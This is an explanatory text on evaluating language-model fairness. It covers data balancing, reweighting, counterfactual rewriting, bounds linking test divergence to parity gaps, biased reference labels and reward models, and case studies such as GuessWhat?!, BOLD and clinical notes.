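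Balancing each attribute separately can leave some combinations of attributes rare. A data set with 450 Black men, 50 Black women, 50 white men and 450 white women is balanced by race and by gender, but Black women make up only 5% of it. *FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021), a method for training classifiers on tabular records, treats every combination of attributes as a separate group and measures unfairness as the difference between the best-treated and worst-treated groups. The drawback is the same as for subjects, since each added attribute at least doubles the number of groups.

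### Removing, reweighting or rewriting items

The simplest way to balance data is *downsampling*, which means discarding items at random from the larger group. Every remaining item is genuine and counts equally. The method also saves money if people have to rate each text. But it can be wasteful. If 50 of 1,000 contexts are about women, downsampling keeps those 50 and 50 others, and discards 90% of the data. A different random draw would also give a somewhat different score.

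*Reweighting* keeps everything and gives more weight to items from the smaller group. Yu and colleagues prefer it for training because removing items leaves part of the data unused. In an evaluation, the benefit is greater precision, though less than the number of items suggests. If the scores vary about equally in every group, a weighted sample is as precise as an unweighted one of size

(Σw)² / Σw²

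where w is the weight of each item. The 1,000 doctors and nurses, with weights of 0.625 and 2.5, are worth 640 equally weighted items, while downsampling would leave 400. With 50 women among 1,000 contexts, reweighting is worth 190 items and downsampling leaves 100. In both cases, everything the evaluator learns about women still comes from the same 50 contexts. No weight can help if a cell is empty.

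*Counterfactual rewriting* can fill an empty cell. The evaluator copies each item and changes the group, so a passage about John the counselor becomes one about Jane the counselor. Data that include both versions of each item are balanced within every subject. They also satisfy score parity on any score that the change of group does not affect, which neither downsampling nor reweighting guarantees.

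Language models have long been able to do the rewriting. *FAIRPAIR* (Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick, 2024), a method for comparing how models write about two groups, used GPT-3.5 to change John to Jane in passages by six older models. Between 97.8% and 99.7% of the rewrites passed automatic checks for the right opening sentence, no remaining mention of John and few changed words. The checks did not test whether the meaning stayed the same. In one printed example, "you forget something" became "you don't forget something", a reversal that a count of changed words can easily miss.

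The scoring program may also react to the change in the protected attribute. Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues took a sentence that called a white man bigoted and replaced "white" with "black" throughout. A standard toxicity classifier rated the new sentence 14% more likely to be toxic and 43% more likely to be an insult than the original. Goal data built from such pairs would fail score parity because of the classifier alone. To avoid this, the researchers have the model continue both prompts, then rewrite one continuation so that both are about the same person, Jane, before comparing them.

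Rewriting also doesn't work for some material. If the correct answer depends on the group, as it does for the US military draft, simply swapping the group produces a false statement. If the context is a photograph of a man, changing "he" to "she" in the dialogue makes the goal text wrong unless someone changes the photograph too. Rewritten copies also add less information than new items because, as Sicilia and Alikhani point out, augmenting data in this way makes items depend on one another. A set of 1,000 texts and their 1,000 rewrites is therefore not equivalent to 2,000 independent texts.

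Reweighting is a sensible default for most evaluations if every cell has a reasonable number of items. If some cells are nearly empty and the content should be the same for both groups, rewriting is worth the extra checking. If some cells are nearly empty but the content should differ between groups, someone has to collect more data.

### Training on balanced data

Developers also train models on balanced data, hoping that a model will not learn an association missing from its training data. Schrouff and colleagues investigated when this works for classifiers. In their first task, a neural network had to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5. The researchers added a patch of red or blue noise to each image and made its colour a strong clue to the answer. They then tested the network on images in which colour and answer were unrelated. Accuracy for the worst-off combination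 of colour and answer was 0.380, compared with 0.836 after training on jointly balanced data.

The other tasks were less encouraging. All the accuracies below come from test data without the misleading association.

| Task | Training data | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with coloured noise | Unbalanced | 0.717 | 0.380 |
| Digits with coloured noise | Jointly balanced | 0.880 | 0.836 |
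| Helpfulness of reviews | Balanced by rating only | 0.558 | 0.092 |
| Helpfulness of reviews | Jointly balanced | 0.583 | 0.399 |
| Digits with a second clue | Jointly balanced | 0.647 | 0.555 |
| Digits with entangled colour | Jointly balanced | 0.672 | 0.000 |

Schrouff and colleagues explain the differences by what causes what. They divide each input into the evidence that has no causal connection with the group, such as the shape of a digit, and everything else, such as the colour. They prove that training on jointly balanced data gives the best possible model, with an error rate that does not change when the association between group and answer changes, if two conditions hold:

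1. Among items with the same answer, the evidence is unrelated to the group.
2. Among items from the same group, everything else in the input is unrelated to both the answer and the evidence.

The first digit task meets both conditions. The digit determines the shape, and the colour depends only on the group.

The review task was to predict from the text of an Amazon review whether readers had found it helpful. Here the text influences the answer rather than the reverse, and the first condition fails. For example, if readers are more generous to one group of reviewers, a review from the other group has to be better to get the same rating, so among reviews with equal ratings, quality is related to group. Joint balancing made the model fairer, but its accuracy on data like its training data was 0.574, compared with 0.658 for the model trained on data balanced only by rating.

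The last two digit tasks violate the second condition. In one, a green cross in a corner of the image provided another clue to the answer, which balancing by noise colour did not remove. In the other, the colour depended on the answer and the group together, so one colour appeared only when both had the value 0. That colour guaranteed the answer in training but not in the test images, where the network got every image in one group wrong. Balancing could not prevent this because the clue was in the images, not in the proportions of the data.

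Real photographs gave an intermediate result. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to recognize blond hair in pictures of celebrities, where about half of the women and 7% of the men are blond. Joint balancing raised the accuracy in the worst group from 0.314 to 0.674, still well below the overall accuracy of 0.839. They concluded from further experiments that the network was probably using some other attribute as a clue.

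These are all classification tasks with one answer per item, and a language model that writes whole texts can use many more clues. The conditions still suggest where to expect problems. Suppose a developer balances photographs of tennis players and cooks by gender so that a model will not default to "he" for athletes. A tennis dress reflects both the sport and the player's gender, much like the entangled colour, and a model that relies on it may fail on women who play in shorts.

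Balancing also reduces the amount of training data. An evaluator can make a separate test set for each attribute, but a single model must be trained on one set that suits them all. For GuessWhat?!, Sicilia and Alikhani kept equal numbers of photographs of men and women and dropped every photograph that showed neither. They estimate that this left less than a sixth of the original data for the training stage that used the balanced set. The resulting model did worse on most fairness measures than one trained by the same method without downsampling.

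## What closeness to the goal proves, and what an unequal goal does

Once the goal is balanced and satisfies score parity, an evaluator can draw a firm conclusion about any model whose text comes close to it. Sicilia and Alikhani prove that if the test is the same function as the score, the model's parity gap is at most twice its test divergence:

Δ(model) ≤ 2 · TD

A model with a test divergence of 0.03 therefore has a parity gap of at most 0.06. But if the goal is unequal, showing that the model is close to it can prove that the model is unequal too.

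### Why the gap is at most twice the divergence

Let g₁ and g₀ be the goal text's average scores with and without the attribute, and m₁ and m₀ the averages for the model's text in the same contexts. The model's parity gap is |m₁ − m₀|. TD₁ and TD₀ are again the test divergences within the two groups. The proof has four steps:

1. Split the test divergence by group. Because the goal is balanced, each group has a weight of ½, so TD₁ + TD₀ = 2 · TD.
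2. Move the absolute value outside the average. TD₁ averages the sizes of the individual differences. If we average the differences first, positive and negative ones partly cancel, so the result can only be smaller: |g₁ − m₁| ≤ TD₁, and likewise |g₀ − m₀| ≤ TD₀. This step requires the test to be the score, because otherwise TD₁ and g₁ measure different things.
3. Apply score parity. The goal's two averages are equal, so we can call both of them x.
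4. Apply the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Going from m₁ to m₀ by way of x gives |m₁ − m₀| ≤ |m₁ − x| + |x − m₀| ≤ TD₁ + TD₀ = 2 · TD.

The factor of 2 cannot be smaller. In the earlier example, the model that errs only in contexts about women has a gap of 0.40, exactly twice its test divergence of 0.20 on balanced data.

The guarantee covers only the chosen score and the goal's own contexts, and a large divergence does not prove a large gap. The table shows Sicilia and Alikhani's results for the picture game GuessWhat?!, on a scale of 0 to 100.

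| Training method | Attribute | Test divergence | Largest possible gap | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established method | Female | 28.8 | 57.6 | 52.6 |
| Established method | Male | 33.5 | 67.0 | 23.7 |
| Designed to reduce divergence | Female | 27.2 | 54.4 | 29.1 |
| Designed to reduce divergence | Male | 29.7 | 59.4 | 14.7 |
| Same, with balanced data | Female | 28.9 | 57.8 | 35.8 |
| Same, with balanced data | Male | 30.7 | 61.4 | 2.3 |

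All six gaps are within the bound, but only the first is close to it. Sicilia and Alikhani suggest that the test divergence may also help rank methods by fairness, and between the first two methods the divergence and the gap fell together. The first and third methods are a counterexample, because their female divergences are almost identical but their gaps differ by 17 points.

An evaluator would need a divergence of 2.5 points or less to guarantee a gap of at most 5 points, which may be unattainable if the goal text varies at random. Suppose the goal text and a perfect copy of it each contain independent random mistakes in 10% of texts, in both groups. The two will disagree in 18% of cases, so the theorem allows a gap of up to 36 points when the true gap is 0.

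### When the goal is unequal

The theorem covers only equitable goals, but the same steps work for any goal. Let b be the smaller group's share of the contexts. Each group then has a weight of at least b, so TD₁ + TD₀ is at most TD/b. Without score parity, the detour from m₁ to m₀ has to pass through both g₁ and g₀, which adds the goal's own gap. Exchanging the goal and the model in this argument gives a lower limit as well:

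Δ(goal) − TD/b ≤ Δ(model) ≤ Δ(goal) + TD/b

With a balanced goal, b is ½, and if the goal's gap is 0, the right-hand side is the bound in the original theorem. If a balanced goal has a gap of 0.10 and the model's test divergence is 0.02, the model's gap lies between 0.06 and 0.14. If the smaller group makes up only 5% of the contexts, with the same goal gap and divergence, the model's gap could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.50.

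A model that perfectly copies an unequal goal has the same gap between groups as the goal, because its average score in each group matches the goal's. This holds even if random variation keeps the model's test divergence above zero.

An unequal goal can lead an evaluator to prefer the wrong model. Suppose the goal is balanced, and its text misstates gender in 2% of contexts with A = 0 and 12% of contexts with A = 1. A model that repeats all these mistakes has a test divergence of 0 and a gap of 10 percentage points between the groups' error rates. A second model that is wrong in 2% of contexts in both groups has no gap, but its test divergence is at least ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.05.

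The table adds three more models. The "lowest" divergence is the value if a model's mistakes overlap with the goal's as much as their rates allow. The last column shows the value if the two sets of mistakes are unrelated within each group.

| Model | Error rate, A = 0 | Error rate, A = 1 | Parity gap | Lowest test divergence | Test divergence, unrelated mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rates as the goal | 2% | 12% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.125 |
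| More unequal than the goal | 2% | 17% | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.144 |
| Equal, few errors | 2% | 2% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.087 |
| Equal, many errors | 12% | 12% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.173 |
| No errors | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.07 | 0.070 |

The flawless model ranks last if the other models make the same mistakes as the goal, behind even the model that is more unequal than the goal, but it ranks first if their mistakes are unrelated to the goal's. The damage therefore depends on whether the goal's mistakes are predictable from the context. A model cannot reproduce a random slip, but it can learn to write "he" for every woman with a surfboard if the people who wrote the goal text usually did so. Stereotypes are predictable in this way, so the harmful case is more likely in a fairness evaluation.

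### Earlier work on biased ground truth

Researchers who study classifiers faced this problem before language models were common, because they measure accuracy against recorded labels that may be biased. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate the qualities that a decision should depend on from the measurements used in their place. For example, a college may want to admit students with perseverance but have only their answers to a survey about it.

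Nobody can observe the underlying qualities directly, so any claim of fairness depends on an assumption about them. Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions. Under "what you see is what you get", the measurements are essentially accurate, so it is fair to treat people with similar records similarly. Under "we're all equal", the groups do not differ in the underlying qualities, or the decision-maker should act as if they did not, so a procedure that gives the groups equal results does not discriminate. If the groups do differ in the relevant quality, forcing equal results discriminates against the group that is better at the task.

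A gap in goal text needs the same kind of interpretation. When the score measures errors in naming gender, the evaluator knows the correct word. But if news reports about one religion have lower average sentiment, the cause may be hostile reporters or sadder events, and the evaluator can't tell which from the scores alone.

Even an accurate record may be the wrong goal. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* describes an account of discrimination based on "compounding injustice", in which it is wrong to treat people worse because of the effects of earlier mistreatment. A decision-maker may therefore have to disregard some accurate information.

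Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, investigated how biased labels distort comparisons between models. They needed data with both correct and biased labels, so they simulated some. One data set was entirely artificial. Another started from COMPAS, a collection of Florida criminal records that shows who reoffended within two years. They treated these labels as correct, made a second set biased by group, and trained classifiers on the biased set.

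The fairer classifiers sometimes looked less accurate than an ordinary one when measured against the biased labels, but they were more accurate against the correct labels, and their advantage grew with the amount of bias. This result assumes that the correct labels are distributed equally between the groups, which was not true of COMPAS until the researchers removed some records. When they left the groups unequal, enforcing equal rates reduced accuracy even on the correct labels when the label bias was small, and improved it only when the bias was large.

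*ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark for fairness methods, found a similar reversal without simulating the bias. It used a data set on school performance that has both biased and unbiased labels. The methods with the better trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones.

Equalizing the labels does not necessarily correct them, though. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) cite a US health-care program that used treatment cost to measure patients' need. Because hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients with the same needs, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Labeling more Black patients as high-need would make the rates equal, but it would help only if the added labels went to patients who were actually sick. Favier and colleagues also prove that under some combinations of bias and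 assumptions, minimizing a fairness measure on biased data does not recover the fairest distribution.

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, assume that the labels are correct and that the bias lies in the other data, which are less informative about one group. In their example, qualified people average 4 on an exam in both groups. Unqualified people average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the other, and every set of scores has a standard deviation of 1. If half of each group is qualified, the most accurate pass marks are 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the other. With these marks, 2.3% of qualified people in the privileged group fail, compared with 6.7% in the other.

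Lowering the second group's pass mark to 2 makes the two failure rates equal, but 15.9% of the unqualified people there now pass, and the group's overall error rate rises from 6.7% to 9.1%. On ideal data, where the exam is equally informative about both groups and unqualified people average 0 in each, the same pass mark is instead the most accurate choice for both, with an error rate of 2.3%.

Dutta and colleagues prove that such ideal data always exist in their setting. But the ideal data are not unique, as the researchers acknowledge, and their existence is not evidence that they describe the world. An evaluator who is free to choose the ideal data afterwards can always find some on which the preferred rule looks best. Goal text written or edited to be equitable raises the same worry, so the evaluator should be able to justify it without referring to the models being tested.

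### Unequal preferences and reference answers

For language models, reference answers and human preferences are the counterparts of biased labels. Developers ask people to choose between two responses, train a reward model to predict the choices, and use its ratings to train or assess other models. The ratings then serve as a goal, and a model does well by writing responses that the reward model rates highly.

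People's choices can be unequal. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) examined two large collections in which people had chosen the image that best matched a caption. The researchers took pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman, counted which gender people preferred for each of 42 actions, and found imbalances. They also found imbalances between ethnic groups. Both collections cover images, but developers collect preferences about text in much the same way.

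Most of the evidence about text concerns reward models. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' ratings of paired texts in White Mainstream English and African American Language. The models were on average 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for the African American Language texts, and often gave them lower ratings. In *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), reward models rated isolated words found only in the African American dialect above words found only in Standard American English. In complete reasoning problems, however, they penalized the dialect by an amount that depended on the task and the model. Testing only single words would therefore have suggested a bias in the dialect's favor.

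Averages over several attributes can mislead too. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that leading reward models preferred responses that contradict stereotypes about race and religion, but preferred responses that follow stereotypes about gender and profession. Their overall bias was close to zero only because the two tendencies cancelled out. Of five models the researchers studied closely, the one with the least bias on one data set had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another.

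In translation, a measure can favour the wrong output. An English sentence about "the doctor" may not indicate gender, but its Spanish translation usually has to. *FairQE* (2026) tested programs that rate translations without a reference answer, and found that for most language pairs they rated masculine versions of such sentences higher than feminine ones. These programs would give a higher score to a translation system that always chose the masculine than to one that alternated.

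Good text can also score poorly because the reference answers leave things out. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, shows this for subjects unrelated to protected groups. All the human reviews of a paper together covered an average of only 9.23 of 23 kinds of comment, and an AI reviewer's comments received lower scores if they were of a kind missing from the human reviews. If reference answers about medicine seldom mention symptoms typical of women, the same method would give a lower score to a model that mentions them.

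Some of the problem may come from raters' unreliable answers rather than their prejudice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that for 18.6% of prompts, excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of whether a response was harmful. A reward model's bias may come from such data or from how the model learned from them, but the consequence is the same for an evaluator who uses the model's ratings as a goal.

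### Judging a model by its gap alone

Given these problems, one could reasonably ask why an evaluator should compare a model with goal text at all. The evaluator can measure the parity gap directly in the model's own text, where a biased goal cannot distort it. The model that is wrong in 2% of contexts in both groups would then pass, and the model that copies the unequal goal would fail.

This method works well for a score with an obvious best value, such as error or toxicity, provided that the evaluator reports both group averages and not just their difference. Goal text adds little here. If the text contains no errors, the test divergence on a balanced goal is the average of the model's two error rates.

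The gap alone is not enough to judge a model. In the GuessWhat?! experiment, the model trained with balanced data had a gap of only 2.3 points for the male attribute, but a test divergence of 30.7. If the goal text were free of errors, these figures would mean error rates of about 30% and 32%. Two people read samples of the model's dialogues and judged that it used gendered words correctly in only 66% of them.

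A developer can also close a gap without helping anyone. In Dutta and colleagues' exam example, raising the privileged group's pass mark from 2 to 2.5 makes the exam fail 6.7% of qualified people in each group. The gap closes because more qualified people in the privileged group fail, while the failure rate in the other group stays the same.

Closeness to a good goal rules out text that is equally bad for everyone. If the goal is balanced and its text has an average error rate of x in both groups, the first two steps of the proof show that the model's error rate, averaged over the two groups, is at most x plus the test divergence (TD). If x is 2% and the TD is 0.03, the limit is 5%. The limit is useful only if x is low, which score parity does not ensure.

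Goal text is most useful for scores that have no obvious best value. A model that writes about everyone with a sentiment of 0.9 has no parity gap, but if the goal text averages 0.5, the model's test divergence is at least 0.4. Comparing a model's text with goal text also reveals errors that cancel out within a group. If a model's average sentiment is 0.2 too low for female scientists and 0.2 too high for female nurses, its test divergence for women is at least 0.2, even if its overall average for women is right.

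## Using ordinary human text as the goal

Ordinary human text is plentiful, so using it as the goal avoids the effort of assembling equitable text. Sicilia and Alikhani prove that, under certain assumptions, a model that comes close enough to human text must also be close to an equitable goal, even if the human text is unequal. Whether these assumptions hold depends on what makes the human text unequal.

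### Two sources of inequity

A corpus can be unequal in how often each group appears, or in what people write in a given context. Suppose one encyclopedia has 900 articles about male scientists and 100 about female scientists, and its authors never get a pronoun wrong. Another has 500 of each, but its authors call 60 of the women "he". An evaluator can correct the imbalance in the first by giving the articles about women more weight. Balancing the second by gender would leave its pronoun errors in place, because it already has equal numbers of articles about men and women.

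Real collections of text often represent groups unevenly. *Survival of the Notable* (2024), a study of gender in Wikipedia editors' deliberations, cites a count in which 18.51% of biographies in the English edition were about women. The share was between 17% and 23% in several other large editions, including the French, Arabic and Spanish.

### When closeness to human text is enough

Sicilia and Alikhani's theorem needs two assumptions about how the human data relate to some equitable goal. *Context-awareness* means that, for any given context, people write what the goal text would contain, with the same probabilities. With H for the human data, G for the goal, C for the context and D for the text, this is

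Pr_H(D | C) = Pr_G(D | C)

The two researchers consider ordinary human text a reasonable goal when the context gives enough background, because someone who knows that a scientist is a woman will probably not write "he". Any bias must then come from the proportions, such as more conversations about male doctors than female ones.

*Context-preservation* means that the contexts for each value of the attribute A are the same mixture in both distributions:

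Pr_H(C | A) = Pr_G(C | A)

Reweighting human text by group would not produce the goal if, for example, the goal's contexts about Asian people concerned men and the human ones concerned women. Wikipedia may have a similar problem. According to *Survival of the Notable*, the women with biographies there are on average more notable than the men, which suggests that editors unintentionally hold women to a higher standard. Giving extra weight to the existing articles about women will not produce a goal in which women and men face the same standard.

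Let b be the share of the rarer value of A in the human data. If both assumptions hold, and the text and the attribute reveal nothing more about each other once the context is known, then Theorem 3.2 in the paper gives, apart from sampling error,

TD(goal) ≤ TD(human) / 2b

TD(human) is the model's test divergence from the human data, and TD(goal) is its divergence from the equitable goal. The proof compares how common each context is in the two distributions. Given the context, the human text and the goal text have the same probabilities, so each context contributes the same average difference to both divergences, and only the weights differ. The balanced goal gives the rarer value a weight of ½ instead of b, so no context can be more than 1/(2b) times as common in the goal as in the human data. The average difference can therefore grow by at most that factor.

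If b = 0.1 and the model's divergence from the human data is 0.02, its divergence from the equitable goal is at most 0.1. The parity gap is at most twice that divergence, so it could be as large as 0.2. This happens if the model matches the human text perfectly in nine tenths of the contexts and all the disagreement falls in the remaining tenth.

The two assumptions also imply that the human data are already fair in one respect. In the human data, the average score for contexts with A = a is

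E_H[s | A = a] = Σ Pr_H(c | a) · E_H[s(D, a) | c]

where the sum runs over all contexts c. Context-preservation makes the first factor the same as in the goal, and context-awareness does the same for the second. The human data therefore have the same average score in each group as the goal, and the goal's two averages are equal. Human data that meet the assumptions already satisfy score parity and can fail only on balance. The limit of 0.2 also follows directly from the inequality for unbalanced goals, with a gap of 0 in the human data: 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2.

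The theorem can therefore apply to the first encyclopedia but not to the second, where 12% of the women receive the wrong pronoun. Sicilia and Alikhani define bias as any lack of equity, which includes stereotyped writing, but the only bias this theorem allows is unequal proportions. If the human data have a parity gap, at least one of the assumptions is false. A gap of 0 does not prove the assumptions true, because opposite faults can cancel out.

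### The GuessWhat?! experiment

Sicilia and Alikhani (2023) tested whether training on ordinary human dialogues can make a model more equitable. They used the picture game GuessWhat?!, for which de Vries, Pietquin and colleagues (2016) had paid more than 10,000 online workers to produce 155,280 dialogues about 66,537 photographs. The models were small neural networks trained for this one game, so the results may not carry over to today's general-purpose language models.

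Each model had an encoder that processed the photograph and the dialogue so far, a part that wrote the next question, and a part that guessed the object. The researchers trained it first on human dialogues and then in a second stage that included games against an automated answerer. They compared three methods for the second stage:

- *Cooperative learning*, the established method, alternates between two exercises. In one, the model plays games and learns to guess the object. In the other, it learns to predict the next word in human questions. Both exercises change the encoder, so practice at guessing can make the questions worse.
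- *LEATHER*, named after the researchers' mathematical framework, has the model also guess objects from human dialogues during the first exercise. Sicilia and Alikhani designed it to keep the encoder from changing too much between exercises.
- *Downsampling* is the same as LEATHER, except that the second stage uses a smaller set with equal numbers of photographs labeled as showing women and men.

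The first two methods learn from unbalanced human data. All figures below are on a scale of 0 to 100, and the parity gaps come from balanced test data.

| Method | Parity gap, female | Parity gap, male | Human rating, female | Human rating, male | Objects guessed correctly | Dialogues with a repeated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative learning | 52.6 | 23.7 | 52 | 72 | 55.9 | 58.2 |
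| LEATHER | 29.1 | 14.7 | 68 | 64 | 56.9 | 47.5 |
| Downsampling | 35.8 | 2.3 | 66 | 66 | 58.0 | 43.8 |

LEATHER had smaller gaps than cooperative learning for both attributes, although neither method used balanced training data. This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for it. The gaps come from one training run per method, so we can't tell how much they would vary between runs. Sicilia and Alikhani also chose their labels so that the human data would meet the theorem's assumptions. The experiment therefore tests what follows from those assumptions, but gives no independent evidence that they hold.

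Two annotators each read 50 dialogues per method, and the human ratings are the percentage of dialogues in which they judged that gendered words were used correctly. The paper describes LEATHER as better than cooperative learning on every measure, but LEATHER's rating for the male attribute was 8 points lower. Each rating is based on at most 100 judgments, so a difference between two methods has a margin of error of at least 13 points. The drop for the male attribute could easily be due to chance, and the 16-point rise for the female attribute is not much larger than the margin.

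The experiment also doesn't show how large a gap the theorem allows. Downsampling to equal numbers of photographs of women and men left less than a sixth of the training data, so photographs labeled female probably made up about a twelfth of the original data. With b = 1/12, the gap can be up to 12 times the model's divergence from the human data. The theorem would guarantee a female gap no larger than LEATHER's 29.1 points only if that divergence were at most about 2.4 points. Sicilia and Alikhani report only the divergence on balanced test data, which was 27.2.

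### Labels when players disagree

Sicilia and Alikhani argue that the human data satisfy score parity. A photograph has A = 1 only if every human dialogue about it contains a listed word, so they reason that the label always matches the presence of a listed word and the error score is always 0. This is true if all the players used a listed word or none did, but not if only some did.

Suppose two people play the game with a photograph of a woman. One asks "Is it the woman?" and the other asks "Is it on the left?". The players disagree, so A = 0, and the first dialogue counts as an error even though the question was correct. Dialogues with A = 1 cannot contain this kind of error, because they all have a listed word. The error rate is therefore 0 when A = 1 and above 0 when A = 0, so score parity fails.

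The size of the gap depends on how often players disagree. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs with two dialogues each, 200 of the photographs show a woman, and each player uses a female word for 70% of those 200, independently of the other player. On average, both players use one for 98 photographs, only one player does for 84, and neither does for 18. The A = 0 group then has 902 photographs and 1,804 dialogues, and 84 of those dialogues contain a female word. Its error rate is 84 / 1,804, or 4.7%, so the gap in the goal text is about 0.05.

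A gap of this size would not explain the differences between the training methods, but the labels also put more than half of the photographs of women in the wrong group. The evaluation counts an error whenever a model generates a question about the woman in one of these 102 photographs.

The original collection has an average of only 2.3 dialogues per photograph, so "every player" often means one or two people. Players of the same photograph may also have had different secret objects, and someone looking for a bicycle has less reason to mention a woman. If each combination of photograph and object has its own label, there are only about 1.2 dialogues per combination. Disagreements would then be rare, but the label would usually record only one person's word choice. If that person called a woman "he", the photograph would count as showing a man, and the mistake would not show up in the data.

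The parity argument is also hard to reconcile with the theorem's independence assumption. If the label always matches the words in the dialogue, then we can learn something about the dialogue from the label, unless all players given the same photograph and object would make the same choice about whether to use a female word.

*Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) handles disagreement by taking gender labels from two captions of each image and keeping the image only if both indicate the same gender. Dropping the mixed cases in GuessWhat?! would remove the errors from the A = 0 group and restore score parity, but the evaluation would then cover only photographs that people agree on.

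Labels from people who were asked directly about gender would avoid the circularity. The GuessWhat?! photographs come from COCO, a public image collection for which such labels exist. *BioPro* (2025), a paper on gender fairness in image captioning, reports that 10,780 COCO images have an explicit gender label and another 3,410 are marked "unsure", for instance because the person is facing away. With these labels, an evaluator could check whether players wrote "he" about women and treat the unclear cases separately.

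### The cost of discarding data

Sicilia and Alikhani also suggest that downsampling can produce a worse model than training on all the human data, because it leaves fewer independent examples. They call this a conjecture and leave a formal comparison to future work.

The sampling error in the theorem shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. If b = 0.1 and there is one protected attribute, downsampling keeps 20% of the data, so the sampling error grows by a factor of 1/√0.2, or about 2.2. Training on the full unbalanced data avoids this increase, but the theorem then multiplies the whole limit, including the sampling error, by 1/(2b) = 5. The limit is therefore lower with downsampling in this simple case, though the formulas do not settle which method is better in general.

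The researchers acknowledge the larger factor but point to further drawbacks of downsampling. A developer has to estimate b from the same data before balancing them, which adds another error. Balancing several attributes at once may also require discarding much more data. These drawbacks could reverse the comparison. But the formulas only give upper limits on how bad each method can be, and the method with the higher limit may still do better in practice.

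The experiment doesn't decide the question either. Sicilia and Alikhani write that LEATHER did better than downsampling on everything except the male gap, but the model trained on downsampled data also guessed more objects correctly, repeated itself in fewer dialogues and had a slightly higher human rating for the male attribute. The downsampled set was smaller than the full data and also contained only photographs with a gender label, so isolating the effect of size would require comparing it with an equally small random sample of the full data.

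### Wikipedia as a baseline

Evaluators used human text as a standard for fairness before this theorem existed. BOLD, published in 2021, has 23,679 English prompts based on Wikipedia about professions, gender, race, religion and political ideology. A model continues each prompt, and the evaluator scores the result for qualities such as toxicity and compares it with human-written Wikipedia text. Most of the three models tested at the time showed more bias than Wikipedia in all five areas.

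That was useful evidence against those models. But the survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) cautions that BOLD may inherit biases from Wikipedia. An evaluator can therefore use the baseline to show that a model is more biased than Wikipedia, but not to judge how fair Wikipedia itself is.

How biased a model appears relative to people also depends on whose writing serves as the baseline. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) examined masculine generics, the use of masculine forms for mixed groups or for people whose gender is unknown. Every model tested had a significantly higher overall rate of this bias than one collection of human answers, but the models had about the same rate as a second collection.

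### What people write once they know the context

Context-awareness is most plausible for pronouns, because there is a correct word and most writers know it. It is much less certain for emphasis and tone. Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024), in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, studied phrases such as "female carpenter" and "male nurse" in large collections of text from Reddit and Wikipedia. They expected that people might mention gender when it was unusual for the job, as people mention a banana's color when it is blue. They found little support for this. On Reddit, people mentioned gender, whether male or female, more often for occupations with more women, with a correlation of 0.49. The pattern was weaker in Wikipedia.

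These counts suggest that people treat gender as more relevant to some jobs than to others, but they are only indirect evidence of context-awareness. When a writer says only "carpenter", the researchers cannot tell whether the carpenter was a man or a woman. A stricter test would give people the same context with only the gender changed.

In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with university students. Each student read a short biography and wrote a career plan for the person in it. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. A classifier then measured the share of sentences in each plan that were "agentic", meaning they described independent, goal-directed or successful behavior.

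Among the 40 students who wrote without AI, the average share was 0.750 for men and 0.632 for women, a gap of 0.117. The data were balanced, with 20 essays about each gender, and the biographies were the same apart from the gender cues. The gap therefore came from what the students wrote, and reweighting by gender cannot correct it.

The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from 0.013 to 0.227, so the true difference could be slight. The students all attended one university, and most students in the wider study were men. Even so, the theorem assumes there is no inequity of this kind.

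Hossain and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model from Meta, write 800 essays from the same biographies under each of two prompts. When the prompt told it to consider only the person's experience and skills, its averages were 0.610 for men and 0.591 for women, a gap of 0.019. If an evaluator used the students' essays as the goal, this model's test divergence would be at least

½ |0.750 − 0.610| + ½ |0.632 − 0.591| ≈ 0.09

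The model would lose points partly for being more even-handed than the students. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because it was prompted to avoid stereotypes. The other prompt, designed to produce stereotypes, raised its gap to 0.343, almost three times the students'.

Professional writing can have the same problem. In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 13 million notes by 12,027 clinicians in a US health system. They looked for language that undermined a patient's credibility, such as "claims" or "poor historian", and language that supported it, such as "reliable historian".

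The odds that a note contained undermining language were 1.55 times as high for Black patients as for white patients. Some of that difference reflected the circumstances in which clinicians were writing. The ratio fell to 1.46 after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, insurance and use of an interpreter, and to 1.29 after they also adjusted for certain diagnoses, the department and the type of clinician. Supporting language was less common for Black patients, with an adjusted ratio of 0.82. Both differences were reversed for Asian patients.

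An observational study cannot adjust for everything a clinician knows, so some of the remaining difference may come from the context. But after the adjustments, it is hard to attribute the whole difference to Black patients being overrepresented in particular departments or diagnoses. The difference is also easy to miss in a parity gap, because fewer than 1% of all notes contained undermining language and the unadjusted rates for Black and white patients differed by only about 0.4 percentage points.

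The choice of score also matters. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* found that Black patients had higher odds of stigmatizing language in their records, but also higher odds of language that respected their preferences or autonomy. These two differences might cancel out in a single score for how positive the notes were.

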